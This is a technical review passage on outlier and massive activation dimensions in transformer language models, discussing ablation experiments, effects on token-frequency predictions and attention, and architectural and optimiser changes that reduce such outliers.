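In many BERT attention heads, nearly every token attends to the same few tokens, often the special markers or punctuation. These show up as vertical stripes on a plot of attention weights where each row is an attending token and each column is a token it attends to. Puccetti and colleagues plotted the 12 heads of layer 10 for one MNLI example. The stripes were clear in the intact model and disappeared when they zeroed both outliers.

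The evidence that removing the outliers eliminates the stripes comes from one pair of sentences. A larger analysis ran 1,500 WikiText-2 sequences through the intact model and correlated the attention each token received with its values at dimensions 308 and 381. Both dimensions had much higher correlations than random ones, which averaged about zero. The correlations varied between layers and heads, and were negative in some of the first and last layers. This analysis supports a link between outliers and attention, but it doesn't test the effect of removing the outliers.

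By layer 10, the hidden state has already passed through nine layers without the outliers. The stripes could disappear because the attention keys no longer receive a large value in dimension 308 or 381, or because the rest of the hidden state has changed. Zeroing the outliers only in layer 10's attention input would help distinguish between these explanations.

Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize that BERT does worse on tasks after ablation because it can no longer focus on the special tokens. One could test this by restoring the original attention weights in the ablated model. If accuracy recovered, the lost attention would be a cause of the damage.

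### Zeroing last-layer outliers in eight models

Macocco and colleagues avoided damage to later layers by zeroing outliers only in the last layer's output. They tested eight text-generating models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 fragments from WikiText-103. The models read the first 100 words of each 101-word fragment and predicted the first token of the last word.

In the table, "distinct tokens" is the number of different tokens a model predicted over the whole test. The slope is how steeply the number of times a model predicts a token rises with the token's frequency in the corpus, with both on a logarithmic scale. At a slope of 1, a token that is ten times as common gets ten times as many predictions. Each pair of numbers is for the intact model and the model without its outliers.

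| Model | Outliers | Accuracy (%) | Distinct tokens | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0 / 34.3 | 7,504 / 11,116 | 1.35 / 0.74 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6 / 41.9 | 6,334 / 7,098 | 1.23 / 1.06 |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2 / 41.8 | 8,034 / 12,030 | 1.26 / 0.86 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1 / 41.0 | 8,317 / 13,320 | 1.24 / 0.64 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9 / 32.2 | 8,171 / 11,233 | 1.22 / 0.95 |
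| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7 / 42.5 | 7,911 / 9,026 | 1.34 / 1.25 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4 / 48.0 | 8,229 / 8,539 | 1.30 / 1.26 |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4 / 30.2 | 8,029 / 1,821 | 1.27 / 1.72 |

In the first five models, zeroing the outliers lowers accuracy by 5 to 18 points and makes the predictions more varied. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changes accuracy by more than 0.1 points. For pythia-12b, the slope of log prediction count against log token frequency falls from 1.35 to 0.74, so a token ten times as common gets about 5 times as many predictions instead of 22.

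All the intact models have slopes above 1, so they predict common tokens more often than those tokens occur in the corpus. This isn't necessarily a fault. If "the" has a 30% chance of being right in each of ten contexts and no other token has a better chance, a model should guess "the" all ten times, although it will be right only about three times. In four of the first five models, ablation moves the slope closer to 1 but lowers accuracy.

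Shifting a model's predictions toward common tokens does not necessarily bring them closer to the corpus frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia-410M that brings predictions closer to those frequencies by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones, the opposite of what they had expected.

### Keeping only the outliers

The lower slopes fit the idea that outliers promote common tokens, but they show only the effect of removing the outliers. Macocco and colleagues therefore also ran the reverse test, zeroing every last-layer dimension except the outliers and comparing the results with those from keeping an equal number of random dimensions. Counting only tokens that the intact model also predicts at least once, the table gives the most frequent prediction if it appeared more than 1,000 times.

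| Model | Accuracy, only outliers | Distinct tokens, only outliers | Distinct tokens, only random | Most frequent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 4.7% | 195 | 7,254 | "the" (15,272 times) |
| mistral-7b | 1.7% | 712 | 4,518 | "the" (1,665) |
| llama-8b | 1.2% | 150 | 2,367 | "in" (15,172) |
| olmo2-13b | 7.4% | 655 | 5,787 | "the" (21,532) |
| qwen-14b | 1.3% | 710 | 10,236 | a space (11,967) |
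| opt-13b | 0.0% | 85 | 281 | "I" (46,181) |
| gemma-9b | 0.1% | 79 | 373 | a space (1,762) |
| stable-12b | 0.0% | 96 | 947 | none |

With only random dimensions, accuracy was below 0.1% in every model. Pythia-12b reached 4.7% with 36 dimensions, but this requires little knowledge of the context. "The" and "a" together are the right answer 7.5% of the time, so always guessing the more common one would score at least 3.75%. The tokens produced are better evidence of what the dimensions do than the accuracy is. Llama's outliers mostly produce "in", "and", commas and opening brackets, and those of pythia-12b produce "the" and "a". Mistral fits this pattern less well, since its most frequent outputs also include "two" and "large".

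This test gives better evidence of the outliers' function than errors after ablation do. Those errors depend on how the rest of the network responds to the loss, whereas here the researchers kept only the outliers and observed their effect. The resulting vector is still very unusual, but no attention or feed-forward sublayer processes it, and the unembedding matrix applies the same multiplications and additions to any vector.

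### How the outliers add to a token's score

Because a token's score is a sum, one can also divide it into exact contributions without removing anything. With h and U again standing for the last layer's output and the unembedding matrix, and O for the set of outlier dimensions, the score of token w is

$$z_w = \underbrace{\sum_{i\in O} U_{wi}\,h_i}_{\text{outliers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i\notin O} U_{wi}\,h_i}_{\text{all other dimensions}}$$

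The outliers raise a token's score when its matrix entries have the same signs as the outlier values, especially when the entries are large. Macocco and colleagues found that in many outlier dimensions, the entries correlate with token frequency, positively or negatively, much more strongly than in ordinary dimensions. A negative correlation can also raise the scores of common tokens if the outlier's value is negative.

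In pythia-12b, the 36 outliers add about 5 to the scores of the tokens they favour, roughly as much as the other 5,084 dimensions add when the model predicts those tokens. Raising one token's score by 5 relative to another's multiplies its odds against that token by about 150. The outliers give "the" this boost even when the model correctly predicts another token. When it predicts "States", for example, the outliers still add much more to the score of "the" than to that of "States", but the other dimensions more than make up the difference.

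An example with invented scores shows why the ablation changes some predictions and not others:

| Context | Candidate | From outliers | From the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the United …" | "States" | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| | "the" | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| "she opened …" | "the" | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| | "her" | 1 | 6 | 7 |

With the outliers zeroed, the model still predicts "States" in the first context, but its prediction in the second changes from "the" to "her". Over thousands of contexts, its predictions become more varied, and it predicts common tokens less often.

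In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, the final version of their paper, Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers provide a nearly constant push towards common tokens, which the other dimensions override when the context calls for something else. This analysis uses the model's normal activations, so it avoids the misleading values that an ablation introduces. Part of it is circular, because the researchers defined the favoured tokens as those that the outliers predict on their own, and the outliers would therefore be expected to raise those tokens' scores. The informative findings are that these tokens are mostly common ones and that the outliers still favour them when they are wrong for the context.

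Early in training, pythia-12b favoured common tokens without needing outliers, which later took over at least part of that function. After 500 training steps, the model already overpredicted words such as "the", "that" and "and", even though it had only one outlier and zeroing it changed almost nothing. More outliers appeared at around step 3,000, and removing them became more harmful as training went on.

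It is not known whether the outlier dimensions account for most of the frequency effect in the finished model. The frequency direction that Liu and colleagues found can involve every dimension, and they did not report how much of it lies in the outliers. They tested the direction by changing its contribution in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved 87.7% of 1,536 school maths problems before the change. Reducing the contribution by 35% eliminated 14.3% of the errors, while strengthening it or making equally large changes in a random direction made the model worse. The 35% reduction was the best of several settings, and only two of the nine models they tested improved significantly. But the random-direction result makes it unlikely that the improvement came only from the size of the change.

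### The three models that do not fit

In opt-13b and gemma-9b, zeroing the outliers lowers accuracy by less than half a point. The outliers have large values, but their contributions to the favoured tokens' scores add up to almost zero. With only its outliers, opt-13b predicts "I" for 92% of the fragments, but this preference is very weak. The prediction is the token with the highest score, however small its lead, and the median probability of the correct token is close to what it would be if all 50,272 tokens were equally likely.

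Removing the outliers of stable-12b has a different effect. Accuracy falls by 19 points, the largest drop of any model, and the model then predicts common tokens more often, as BERT does. When only the outliers are kept, the model gives the correct token a far lower probability than a uniform guess would. Perhaps the outliers normally offset a strong push towards common tokens from the other dimensions. Macocco and colleagues do not explain this model's behaviour. Dimensions that are large in the last layer evidently don't all have the same function.

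### Why do BERT and the newer models shift in opposite directions?

Macocco and colleagues suggest that their results may conflict with those of Puccetti and colleagues because the studies used different types of model or chose outliers differently. The type of model can't fully explain the conflict, since stable-12b is a text generator like the other seven models but still shifts in the same direction as BERT.

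The selection rule probably matters more. Puccetti and colleagues selected dimensions by their weights throughout BERT and the damage from removing them. Macocco and colleagues looked only for large values in the last layer, so the two sets may have little in common. But neither rule depends on which tokens a dimension favours, so the rules alone don't explain why the shifts are opposite.

A better explanation is that the researchers changed different layers. In the newer models, zeroing the last layer's outliers removes only their direct effect on the token scores. In BERT, zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 in all twelve layers disrupts almost all later computation. The model then falls back on common words, which could easily hide any direct effect the outliers have on word frequency. If so, both studies' observations are correct, but BERT's errors reveal little about what its outliers do.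 The result for stable-12b remains an exception because there was no later layer to disrupt.

Two experiments could check this. The first would zero dimensions 308 and 381 only in BERT's last layer and count its predictions again, although BERT's more complicated prediction step would make the result less direct than in the newer models. The second would zero outliers throughout pythia-12b, choosing dimensions that are large in its early and middle layers. If pythia-12b then started overusing common words, as BERT does, damage to later layers would be enough to explain the conflict.

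## Can a model do without outlier dimensions if it is trained to?

A model can usually do without outlier dimensions if it is trained to, at least at the sizes researchers have tried. Zeroing BERT-base's two outlier dimensions before fine-tuning lowers the score by at most 2.9 points on any of eight language tasks, whereas zeroing them after fine-tuning lowers it by up to 44. Several teams have also trained models that have much smaller outliers and predict text about as well as usual. A trained network can therefore depend on a dimension that its task does not require. It is less clear whether the retrained models no longer perform the outliers' function or perform it in another way.

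### Zeroing BERT's outliers before fine-tuning

Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed dimensions 308 and 381 in all twelve output LayerNorms of pre-trained BERT-base, then fine-tuned the model on each GLUE task. The table shows the change in points compared with a normally fine-tuned BERT.

| Task | Both outliers zeroed after fine-tuning | Both zeroed before | Ten random dimensions zeroed before |
|---|---|---|---|
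| CoLA | −32.3 | −2.9 | +0.9 |
| QNLI | −12.2 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| SST-2 | −20.8 | −1.7 | −0.06 |
| STS-B | −44.1 | −1.6 | −0.05 |
| MNLI | −27.9 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| MRPC | −8.6 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QQP | −13.0 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| RTE | −10.0 | −0.7 | +0.6 |

The remaining loss averages about 1.5 points (the paper's text gives 1.1, which does not match its table). It is probably real, since all eight scores fell, but each score comes from a single run. On RTE, zeroing dimension 308 alone lowered the score by 5.1 points and zeroing dimension 381 alone raised it by 4.0, so differences of a few points on that task mean little.

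The paper doesn't specify whether the zeroed weights stayed at zero during fine-tuning. If they were free to change, BERT might have regrown its outliers, though fine-tuning on the small tasks was too short for much regrowth. STS-B has about 5,700 training examples, which makes roughly 360 steps at the batch size used. With Adam, the usual optimiser for BERT, a weight moves by at most about the learning rate per step, here 0.00005, so a zeroed weight could have reached only about 0.02. The original bias at dimension 308 in layer 1 is −1.325, so BERT must have recovered on STS-B mainly by adjusting other weights. On MNLI, with nearly 25,000 steps, regrowth is possible.

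GLUE is also an easy test. Kovaleva and colleagues expected a strong recovery because even a BERT with random weights instead of pre-trained ones can learn these tasks fairly well. A harder test, which they do not report, would be to resume pre-training with both dimensions fixed at zero and see whether the masked-word loss returns from 4.53 to 2.30.

### Why recovery doesn't mean the dimension was idle

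In the earlier example, a vector holds the same number twice, in coordinates *a* and *b*, and a later layer computes *q* = 2*a* + 0*b*. Zeroing *a* sets *q* to 0, but further training can restore *q* by changing the weights to 0*a* + 2*b*. The recovery shows that *b* can replace *a*, but the layer used only *a* before the ablation, which is why zeroing *a* did harm.

A constant is even easier to replace. If dimension 308 has a steady value of −1.5 and a weight of 0.4 connects it to some entry of the attention key, it contributes −0.6 to that entry. BERT's keys have learned biases, so lowering that entry's bias by 0.6 after the dimension is removed restores the entry exactly.

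Retraining also compensates for disturbed activations. If zeroing an outlier makes the other coordinates too large for the next sublayer, fine-tuning can shrink the weights that multiply them. The recovery could therefore mean either that BERT rebuilt a lost function elsewhere or that it adapted to a disturbance. It shows only that these tasks can be solved without dimensions 308 and 381.

### BERT with attention heads that can do nothing

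Another approach is to change the architecture so that large values are less likely to form. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, first examined the outliers in the feed-forward output of a BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI. In layers 10 and 11, more than 97% of them were at separator markers, full stops and commas. The *Supplementary materials for Quantizable Transformers* (2023) list seven affected dimensions, including 308 and 381, although most of the outliers were in 180 and 720.

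They argue that an attention head sometimes has nothing useful to add. Its attention weights must still sum to one, so it directs nearly all of them to tokens such as separators, whose value vectors are close to zero. This requires large differences between attention scores. In a sequence of 128 tokens, one token receives 99.9% of the attention only if its score exceeds the others by about 12. Training keeps pushing the scores apart because no finite difference makes the other weights exactly zero. LayerNorm shrinks large values, so the previous layer has to produce very large ones to create these differences.

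Bondarenko and colleagues tested two changes. Clipped softmax stretches each attention weight p and cuts off the result at 0 and 1:

$$p' = \mathrm{clip}\big((1+a)\,p - a,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

With a = 0.025, the setting reported for BERT, every weight below about 2.4% becomes zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each token 0.8%, so it adds nothing. The other change, gated attention, here uses a separate factor between 0 and 1 for each head and token.

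Each model was trained from scratch, twice per setting. The largest activation is measured at the output of the attention layers, and the last column gives the perplexity after the weights and activations are converted to 8 bits.

| Model | Attention | Perplexity | Largest activation | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT-base | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
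| BERT-base | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT, 125M | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT, 125M | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT, 125M | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |

The BERT results are the clearest evidence that a model can do masked prediction well without huge activations. Clipped softmax reduced the largest activation 34-fold, and perplexity improved slightly. That improvement may have little to do with outliers, because the best perplexity of all (4.35) came from a milder setting in the supplement, where the largest activation was still 198.

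The results for Meta's OPT are more mixed. The 8.7 in the table comes from a run that also penalised large LayerNorm scaling factors. That penalty alone reduced the standard model's largest activation from 340 to 88, and gating alone reduced it to about 36. Clipped softmax made OPT worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, gating lowered the largest activation from 428 to 67, but the 8-bit perplexity was still 30, compared with 12 at full precision.

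Gating does not always remove outliers in larger models. The 2-billion-parameter gated models in the outlier-driven rescaling study still had activations of up to 2,800. Bondarenko and colleagues also did not report zeroing the largest dimensions that remained in their new BERTs, so those dimensions could still matter more than ordinary ones.

### GPT-2 with explicit attention biases

Sun and colleagues tried a similar remedy for massive activations. They gave each attention head one extra key k′ and one extra value v′, both learned and the same for every input:

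$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\,k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

The extra key-value pair acts like a token that is always present, so a head can direct surplus attention to it and receive a constant vector. The researchers trained three versions of GPT-2 on about 2 billion tokens each: a standard one, one with a learned extra token at the start of every text, and one with the extra keys and values. All three reached 3.04 on held-out text. The paper calls this perplexity, but it must be the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. Only the version with extra keys and values had no massive activations, and most of its attention went to the extra pair, even in the first layer.

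Three simpler additions did not eliminate the massive activations: an extra key and value fixed at zero, an extra feature in the queries and keys, and a learned vector added to the attention output. Apparently, letting a head attend to nothing isn't enough, and neither is supplying a constant without a key that the head can attend to.

Mean ablation showed that Llama models need only a constant from their massive activations, and GPT-2 stops producing the huge values when it can learn a suitable constant directly. This suggests that massive activations supply a constant, and that the learned one takes over this function. But GPT-2 is an easy test case, because zeroing its massive activations barely hurts it anyway. Sun and colleagues did not retrain a model like LLaMA2-7B, which collapses without its massive activations.

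### RoBERTa without positional embeddings

A model trained without positional embeddings had no outlier dimension, but it was a much worse language model. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao trained two RoBERTa-base models from scratch on Wikipedia, one with positional embeddings and one without. In the model with positional embeddings, dimension 81 held the largest value in 82.6% of token vectors, and the perplexity was 4.3. The model without them had no such dimension and a perplexity of 354.0.

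Without positional embeddings, RoBERTa has no information about word order, so it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This alone would make its predictions much worse, whatever happened to the outliers, so the poor predictions do not show that RoBERTa needs outliers to predict well.

The researchers concluded instead that outliers are tied directly to positional information. This is plausible, since the same dimensions are extreme in the positional embeddings of the published RoBERTa. But the second model may lack outliers because it learned so little. Large dimensions emerge during training and are more numerous in models that predict better. A fairer comparison would stop training the normal RoBERTa early, when its perplexity is also about 354, and check whether dimension 81 already stands out. Learned position vectors can't be necessary for all large activations, because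 Llama models have none and still develop massive activations.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

A trained model also depends on normalisation but can learn to do without it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by with a fixed number. Doing this in every LayerNorm at once broke GPT-2 small beyond repair, and its loss stayed far above 20 or became NaN. Doing it one LayerNorm at a time, with fine-tuning in between, gave a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for an ordinary GPT-2 after the same amount of fine-tuning.

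Baroni and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On web text, their four models did 0.01 to 0.07 worse than equally fine-tuned ones, and longer training did not close the gap. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports gaps in the same range from a method that phases out every LayerNorm except the last.

However, an average over ordinary text can miss rare failures. On a broader collection, the XL model's median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130. A very small number of passages caused the high mean, and most of them contained symbols, such as control characters, that the fine-tuning text lacked.

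In ordinary GPT-2 models, the first token's vector grows enormously in an early layer and shrinks again near the end. In the models without LayerNorm, the same team found that it stayed about as long as the other tokens' vectors throughout. They had added a penalty for uneven vector sizes to stabilise training, but the vector also stopped growing so large without the penalty. Attention heads still often concentrated on the first token. In GPT-2 medium, the rate of these "attention sinks" fell only from about 55% to 45%, so heads can concentrate on that token without its vector containing a huge value.

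Removing LayerNorm may have forced the model to stop producing the huge first-token values. LayerNorm reduces a value of 3,000 at dimension 447 to about 28 before it enters a sublayer. A fixed divisor suited to ordinary tokens would leave it far larger. Heimersheim had to give the first token its own, larger divisor and removed it only towards the end of fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2 can predict nearly as well without these values, but not that they were useless when the model had LayerNorm.

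### A test in which the outliers came back

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues that outliers are more than a by-product of architecture. The residual stream is both a workspace that layers overwrite and the source of the final prediction. If massive activations exist because these two uses conflict, a separate stream for the prediction should remove them. Vemula trained models with two streams: a scratch stream D that layers can write to and erase from, and a protected stream C that they can only add to. By the end of training, the models predict from C alone.

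The table describes the largest dimension in the stream used for prediction in models with 290 million parameters. "Size" is the largest dimension's average magnitude divided by the median dimension's. "First-token ratio" is the dimension's magnitude at the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens.

| Model | Size | First-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
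| Two streams | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Two streams, with a stronger penalty on writing to C | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The protected stream has a smaller outlier than the standard model, but the outlier is concentrated on the first token. Penalising writes to C made the outlier more concentrated. Vemula takes this as evidence that the model needs the feature and rebuilds it wherever the model makes its predictions.

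A simpler explanation is that the outlier may have been copied from D to C. Each layer adds to C by passing the contents of D through a learned map that initially copies them exactly, and the outlier is in dimension 22 of both streams. The standard model is also an odd baseline, because its own outlier is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so the two-stream model can hardly have rebuilt a first-token feature that the standard one lacked. Vemula trained each model once and did not report zeroing the outlier in C, which would have tested whether the model uses it.

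Even taken at face value, Vemula's result doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment with extra keys and values. Vemula gave the model a different place to store its answer, while Sun and colleagues gave it a different way to dispose of surplus attention. If attention creates the need for massive activations, only the second change should remove that need.

### Changing the optimiser

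Outliers also depend on how a model is trained. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, measured them with a kurtosis, K, calculated from each dimension's typical (root-mean-square) size s over many tokens:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^2\Big)^2}$$

K is 1 when all d dimensions are equally large and approaches d when one is much larger than the rest. With 768 dimensions, K is about 520 if one has size 60 and the others have size 1, and about 11 if the largest has size 10 instead.

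Large outliers appeared even when the normalisation had no scaling factors or biases. Unusual LayerNorm weights, by which Kovaleva and colleagues identified BERT's outliers, therefore can't be the general cause. He and colleagues then designed an "Outlier Protected" layer with no normalisation of the residual stream. It scales down each sublayer's update and normalises only the queries and keys, to keep attention stable. They also replaced Adam with SOAP, an optimiser discussed below. These are their results for OPT with 125 million parameters, all at the same learning rate:

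| Layer design | Optimiser | K | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-LN | Adam | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard pre-LN | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 |
| Gated attention | Adam | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.0 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.6 |
| Outlier Protected | Adam | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.6 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.9 |

In the last row, the dimensions are almost equally large, yet the model predicts better than the standard one. The new layer also matched the standard loss in a 7-billion-parameter model, where K stayed below 10 instead of exceeding 600. That run used only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so it is weak evidence about models trained for as long as Llama.

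He and colleagues also found that gated attention is sensitive to training details. Its K was 4.5 with the settings used by Bondarenko and colleagues. Removing dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, raised K to 28.8.

### Why Adam could put a large feature in one coordinate

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately:

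$$\Delta\theta_i = -\,\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient and v is a running average of its square. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1), plain gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam's first step moves about equally far along both. If the axes were rotated so that the gradient lay along one of them, Adam would move along that axis alone. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent. This explains how Adam can treat single coordinates as special, but not why large features end up in them.

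Elhage and colleagues attributed outlier dimensions to the Adam optimiser after ruling out other explanations. They trained a model whose normalisation treats all directions alike, and it still developed outliers. Rotating the trained model's residual stream, with matching changes to its weights, barely affected the loss, so the trained model does not depend on those particular axes. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and its sublayers. Its loss was normal and its stream had no outlier dimensions, but the vectors had about as many extreme values as usual when rotated back into the sublayers' own coordinates.

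The optimiser SOAP provides more direct evidence. It runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it keeps adjusting to the gradients, and it cut K from 61.4 to 5.1 in a standard model. He et al. attribute extreme outliers to combining pre-LN with optimisers like Adam, since changing either one greatly reduces them.

### The coordinate and the direction

If the optimiser determines which axes are special, it may be incidental that a large feature occupies one coordinate. The feature itself may still matter. If a rotation spread it evenly over all 768 coordinates, zeroing any one of them would do little, and a researcher might conclude that the model has no critical dimension. Removing the whole direction would do exactly the same damage as zeroing the outlier did before the rotation (as long as the normalisation also treats all directions alike):

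$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u$$

Here u is a unit vector in the feature's direction. Zeroing dimension 308 is the special case where u has a 1 in position 308 and zeros elsewhere.

An identity derived by He and colleagues makes the same point about K. For n token vectors x, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1,

$$n^2 d\,K \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sum_{t} x_{ti}\,x_{tj}\Big)^2 \;=\; \sum_{s,t}\,(x_s\cdot x_t)^2$$

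The right-hand side measures how similar the token vectors are, and rotation doesn't change it. On the left, the first term is large when the similarity comes from a single coordinate, and the second is large when it comes from several coordinates that vary together. If every token has the two-dimensional vector (√2, 0), K is 2, the highest possible value. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees turns them all into (1, 1), and K falls to 1, the lowest possible value, although the tokens are as similar as before.

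A retrained model with a low K or a low maximum activation may therefore still use a large shared feature. One could test this by taking a model trained with SOAP, finding the direction that its token vectors share most strongly, and removing that direction in every layer. If the loss rose as it does in BERT without dimension 308, the model would still depend on such a feature, even though none of its coordinates looked unusual.
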